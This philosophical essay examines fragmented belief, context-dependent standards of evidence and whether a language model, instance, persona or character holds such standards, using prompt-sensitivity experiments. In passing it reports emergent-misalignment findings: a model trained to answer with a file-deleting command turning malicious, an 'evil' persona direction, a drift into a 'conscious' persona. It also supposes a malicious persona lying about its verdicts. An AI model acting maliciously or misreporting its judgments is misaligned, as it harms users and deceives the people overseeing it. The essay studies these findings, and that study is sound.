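### Fragmented belief

Philosophers have described people in a similar way. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls once holding three beliefs that can't all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis says he never believed the contradiction, because his beliefs formed overlapping fragments that came into action in different situations, and no fragment contained all three. After putting the fragments together, he concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

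Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that we need to model a person's beliefs as fragmented even when they are consistent. For example, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether the name is Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." A low credence that the name is Gretl would explain why she can't answer the first question, and a high one would explain her answer to the second, but no single credence explains both. The two questions call for the same information, so her ability to answer depends on the wording.

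Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use an access table to list the information available to a person in each kind of situation. Their character Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears the name Beatrice Ogden, but he can't produce her name when he hears the number. A phone book has the same limitation. In the early 1980s, hackers prized reverse phone books, which sorted the same listings by number, because they could use them to find the name behind a number.

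An access table lists the information a person can use, whereas a context-indexed standard sets how much evidence they require. The two come closer together in Elga and Rayo's later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), which gives each row of the table its own probabilities. Under their rule, a person chooses the option with the best expected result by the probabilities in the current row. Elga and Rayo add that each row could have its own values too. Someone who minded missing a fraud more in one row than in another would then have two thresholds for ordering a check.

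The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but calls them a crude simplification. They also suit some kinds of prompt sensitivity better than others. A model might fail to retrieve a fact stored in its weights much as Lucille fails to retrieve something from memory. But Steve's policy and the facts of his accident were in the prompt under every wording, so it is hard to see what information the model would have been unable to access when the question ended "no or yes".

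### Local traits and practical stakes

John Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have fewer general character traits than we suppose. In one experiment he discusses, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Some later attempts to repeat the result failed. Doris thinks people may still have local traits, such as being helpful after finding a coin, which can be stable over time but apply only in a narrow kind of situation. In 2012, Mark Alfano extended the argument to intellectual virtues. For example, experiments suggest that people solve problems more creatively in a good mood, so perhaps many people are creative only in a good mood.

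A local trait, which is a disposition to behave in a certain way in a particular kind of situation, is quite like a context-indexed standard. But a situation can influence behaviour without giving a reason for it. In one study, people who had just found a coin were more likely to help a stranger, although finding a coin is no reason to help. Doris and Alfano used such results to argue that most people lack the virtues that philosophers had attributed to them. Their work is therefore a good precedent for describing a model's behaviour context by context, but not for calling that behaviour a standard.

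Practical stakes are more plausibly part of a standard. Jason Stanley, and separately Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, have argued that how much evidence a person needs in order to know something depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. In a case Stanley discusses, Hannah is passing her bank on a Friday with a cheque to pay in. The queue is long, and she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. On this view, that memory is enough for her to know that the bank will be open tomorrow if the deposit isn't urgent, but not if she has an important bill to cover.

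Suppose Hannah is 95% sure that the bank will be open, queueing is 1 unit of trouble, and missing the deposit is *L* units. The expected trouble from going home is 0.05*L*. That is 0.25 if *L* is 5, so she should go home, but 5 if *L* is 100, so she should queue. In general, she should go home if her confidence is above 1 − 1/*L*, which is 80% in the first case and 99% in the second.

This conclusion is about what Hannah should do, and a conclusion about what she knows needs a further premise. In *Knowledge*, Brian Weatherson defends the premise that we can take what we know as given when we are working out what to do. If he is right, Hannah doesn't know the bank's opening hours when the bill is due, because she can't take them as given. Opponents reply that the stakes affect only what it is sensible to do, and that she knows the same amount in both cases. On either view, a single rule determines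 when Hannah should rely on her memory, so a change in her threshold when the bill arrives is not evidence that she lacks a rule.

### Can anything break such a standard?

A table of thresholds may only restate the behaviour it should explain. Norby makes this objection to fragments in *Against fragmentation*. He imagines a man, Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict as Lewis's did. A defender of fragments will say that Magellan acts as if a belief is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But "active" just means that the fragment guides his actions, so the claim amounts to saying that he acts as if the belief is true when he acts as if it is true. If psychologists discovered when each belief guides his actions, they could predict his behaviour without mentioning fragments.

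The objection also applies to standards. If we say that a model is strict whenever its strict standard applies, we predict nothing unless we can say in advance when it applies.

The problem gets worse as we divide contexts more finely. Suppose a model's credence that Steve's GPS unit is an accessory stays at 0.7 under 20 wordings, and the model gives a firm verdict under each. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of verdicts.

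| Thresholds we allow | Patterns that fit |
|---|---|
| One for all the wordings | 2 |
| One for each of two kinds of wording, chosen in advance | 4 |
| One for each wording | 1,048,576 |

With one threshold, the model must always answer "yes" or always answer "no". A model that answered by coin toss would fit the table with two thresholds about once in 262,144 attempts, so a good fit would be strong evidence for that table. The same model would always fit the table with 20 thresholds, so a good fit would be no evidence for that one.

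A system with a separate standard for each context can still break one, unless each context occurs only once. When the contexts are coarse, each standard applies to many cases. Suppose Model A's standard for accessory claims is to order a check whenever its credence in fraud is above 20%. If 100 claims exceed that threshold and Model A orders a check on 95 of them, the other five break its standard. Calling those five mistakes raises Kripke's problem again, as it would for a person.

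Elga and Rayo acknowledge the danger that an access table could become a mere list. They want its situations to be fine enough to capture as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, and coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. This requirement rules out the table with 20 thresholds. It also partly answers Norby, because a condition such as "someone gives Jack a number and asks for the name" doesn't refer to what is active in Jack's mind. However, it still allows a coarse, systematic index that has nothing to do with reasoning.

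### Option order, stakes and personas

A defender of context-indexed standards can therefore also require that the contexts be broadly defined, that the thresholds predict new cases, and that the features that distinguish contexts bear on the evidence or the stakes.

The order of the options can meet the first two conditions. When Phi-3-mini chose whichever kind of energy was listed first, it seemed to accept the first option on weaker evidence than the others. A two-row table, with one row for the first option and one for the rest, could predict its answers to many new questions. Order fails only the third condition, because an option's position in a list is not evidence that the option is correct. Similarly, the length of irrelevant text before a problem predicted how soon Rodionov and colleagues' model would stop checking its work, but it has no bearing on the problem.

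The third condition may be too strict. A juror who demands more corroboration from women than from men still has a standard, though a bad one. He is responding to a feature of the case, the witness's sex, so he treats the same witness with the same story the same way however the lawyers phrase their questions. The order of the options isn't part of the case, so a model that responds to it can reach two verdicts on a single case. The condition should probably require only that contexts differ in something about the case, or in what depends on the verdict, whether or not that difference is a good reason for applying a different standard. It would still rule out differences in option order or irrelevant text.

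Stakes meet all three conditions if a model responds to them systematically. Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that some models do, but most of their prompts stated the threshold or implied it through costs or odds. A more revealing test would give a model two insurance claims with equally strong evidence and leave it to work out that wrongly paying for a stolen car costs more than wrongly paying for a stolen GPS unit.

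Personas are harder to classify because only some of them change what is at stake. A model checking brakes as a safety inspector has reason to require more evidence than one writing car advertisements. But a model told to act as a suspicious insurance adjuster and one told to act as a trusting adjuster can read the same claim with the same sum at risk, so only the instruction differs.

In that case, the model may only be portraying the two adjusters. Norby makes a related point about belief. If a friend mentions "the man with the gold tooth", you may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, even though you know the tooth isn't gold. You then behave as if it were gold without believing it, so behaving as if something is true in *some* circumstances isn't enough for believing it. Similarly, requiring strong evidence only while playing the suspicious adjuster isn't enough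 for a model to have the adjuster's standard.

But if two human adjusters disagree about Steve's claim, neither is inconsistent, because they are two people. If each persona were a separate reasoner, we could say the same of the two adjusters the model plays.

### Who or what has the standard?

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask what a language model's mental states belong to, if it has any. Even people who regard a model's beliefs as a useful fiction need an answer, because they have to decide which outputs to explain by the same beliefs.

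One candidate is the model, meaning the function its weights define. Chalmers rejects it because a function is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and produces very different behaviour in different contexts. A particular machine is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York may produce one reply and one in Texas the next, and each handles many other conversations. Chalmers prefers the conversation thread, a virtual entity that lasts as long as the conversation's memory continues, even if the company switches models partway through.

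Beckmann and Butlin think a switch of models produces a new mind. They favour identifying a mind with a virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation. As a model processes text, it stores internal results for each word that attention uses later. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and steered it towards that ending. A different model taking over halfway would receive the words so far but not these internal results. It would have to compute its own, which might steer the line towards "habit" instead.

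They also introduce two candidates based on personas, meaning stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that recur across conversations. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so a conversation can contain two minds, one after the other. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces a given persona's behaviour. All conversations in which the model acts as its usual helpful assistant would then belong to one mind.

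The case for these views rests on persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers found them while studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. Adding activity along an "evil" direction makes a model behave maliciously, and subtracting it suppresses the behaviour. Researchers trained one model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it also said it wanted to invite Hitler to dinner. It can't have learned that from the coding answer, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the vector gives access to patterns of reasoning the model already had.

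In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and compared their internal activity. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from assistant-like roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. During a conversation with repeated questions about its own experience, Qwen3 32B drifted away from the assistant end and began to claim that it was conscious, adopting a persona that Beckmann and Butlin call Aura. Keeping its activity near the assistant end prevented this.

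Beckmann and Butlin then tested how a persona persists. They took a conversation in which Qwen had taken on the persona Aura and altered the stored activity for its own earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the original version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered version always called itself a "language model". The persona therefore persists at least partly through this stored activity.

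This is decent evidence that personas have some reality inside a model, but it doesn't show that they have different standards of evidence. The traits are things like malice, flattery and humour, and a malicious persona could judge insurance claims exactly as the assistant does and then lie about its verdicts. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a more relevant finding by Lampinen and colleagues, that a model's representation of truth can shift with the role it plays, but this concerns beliefs rather than the standard for forming them.

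The model-persona view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin offer only partial evidence that the assistant, the evil persona and Aura have them. They distinguish these from shallower roles, such as Darwin in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments. A suspicious adjuster that a user creates with one sentence is presumably a role too, and the assistant persona is still active beneath it. If so, on both persona views, the suspicious and trusting adjusters would be the same reasoner whenever they appeared in the same conversation.

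### Characters as reasoners

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue on interpretationist grounds that the character a user talks to may itself have a mind, because attributing beliefs and desires to it is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. In the film *Cast Away*, the stranded Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson. A second castaway would have no reason to agree with Chuck about what Wilson thinks, because the ball never does anything that could prove either of them wrong. A chatbot's replies, however, can show two users that they have misjudged it. Keeling and Street hold that a character exists only while a conversation brings it out, and that an instruction as minimal as "You are a pirate" may not be enough to create one.

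Keeling and Street accept that some characters don't have minds of their own. When two friends play a queen and a bard in *Dungeons & Dragons*, we can predict the game by attributing beliefs only to the friends, without treating the characters as two more minds. The friends' beliefs about their characters explain both what the characters do and what happens when someone breaks character. Keeling and Street deny that a language model is like these players, because it has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it produces. But they think the default assistant does have a coherent psychology, so the assistant could be the player when it portrays an adjuster. A single standard, together with the assistant's ideas about suspicious and trusting people, might then explain both adjusters' verdicts.

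Which conflicting verdicts count as inconsistent depends on what we treat as the reasoner. The table shows whether two opposite verdicts on Steve's claim would come from the same reasoner.

| What has the standard | The assistant, in two conversations | One conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura | One conversation in which the company switches models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes | No |
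| Virtual instance | No | Yes | No |
| Thread | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instance-persona | No | No | No |
| Model-persona | Yes | No | No |
| Character | No | Yes, if the drift is gradual | Yes, if the models are similar enough |

Most experiments on prompt sensitivity test each wording in a separate conversation. Four of the six views therefore imply that no reasoner in those experiments contradicted itself, however much the verdicts varied. This makes consistency too easy to achieve, because it avoids contradiction by counting more reasoners, just as the table with 20 thresholds avoided it by counting more standards. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the interpretationists Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman warn against dividing a system too finely, for a similar reason.

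Two instances of a model have the same weights and diverge only because of the text they receive and the random sampling of words, whereas two human adjusters who disagree usually differ in experience or temperament. If one instance approves Steve's claim and the other refuses it because of the order of "yes" and "no", their shared weights explain why the order mattered. We can still attribute particular beliefs to an instance, as Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests we sometimes should. But a standard that every instance was disposed to apply would, in a clear enough sense, belong to the model, and an insurer who uses thousands of instances a day needs to know whether such a standard exists.

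### One standard for adapting to context

A model might instead have a single higher-order standard, a rule for choosing a threshold in each context. Model A has such a rule: it always orders a check when the probability of fraud exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). The rule stays the same even though the threshold it sets varies with the kind of claim. If we describe the standard this way, we also don't have to decide where one kind of context ends and the next begins, because *r* can take any value.

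Elga and Rayo treat logical competence in a similar way. A rational person shouldn't be less confident of an obvious consequence than of the claim it follows from. But a long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so someone who met this standard for every step at once could never be less confident of the theorem than of the axioms, even without having seen the proof. Elga and Rayo therefore make competence a feature of the whole access table. As a person's attention moves from one step to the next, the next batch of obvious consequences should become available. One row of the table isn't enough to tell whether someone is competent, just as Model A's threshold for scratched paint isn't enough to identify its rule.

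A higher-order standard can be trivial too. A model's weights define one function from contexts to probabilities, and the model conforms to it whatever it answers, so the function is more like one of Pollock's laws than one of his norms. "Respond as the context requires" is also trivial if we decide what the context required only after seeing the response. A higher-order standard is worth attributing only if it specifies beforehand which features should change the threshold and which shouldn't.

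Model A's rule does this. A model would break the rule if it used different thresholds for two descriptions of the same costs, as some weaker models did when Smolin and Wilder presented a decision as a bet. It would also break the rule if it kept its threshold at 20% when *r* rose from 4 to 19, although it would then pass a test that checked only for stability. Gemma 3 27B failed in a similar way when it barely responded to the required confidence level until Kumaran and colleagues reworded the instruction.

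A fixed bias wouldn't break the rule in the same way, just as a model with a fixed bias in weighing evidence still has a standard. If a model consistently treated a missed fraud as half as costly as the prompt stated, its thresholds for the four kinds of claim would be 50%, 33%, 18% and 9.5%, and a single rule would still predict how it handled the fire damage.

A reasoner with a standard for adapting should also respond to evidence about its own judgment. *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates evidence about evidence with a newspaper report that palaeontologists have strong new evidence about what caused the dinosaurs' extinction. Similarly, a record of a model's own reversed verdicts suggests that its judgments about borderline accessories are unreliable, though it provides no information about GPS units themselves.

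An experimenter could show a model such a record and then ask it about new objects. If the model follows a standard for adapting, it should become less confident about a removable phone holder, for example, but not about a roof rack. If it becomes less confident about everything, it may only be deferring to the criticism. The experimenter would also have to present the record in several equivalent wordings, because a model's response to evidence of its own unreliability could itself depend on the prompt.
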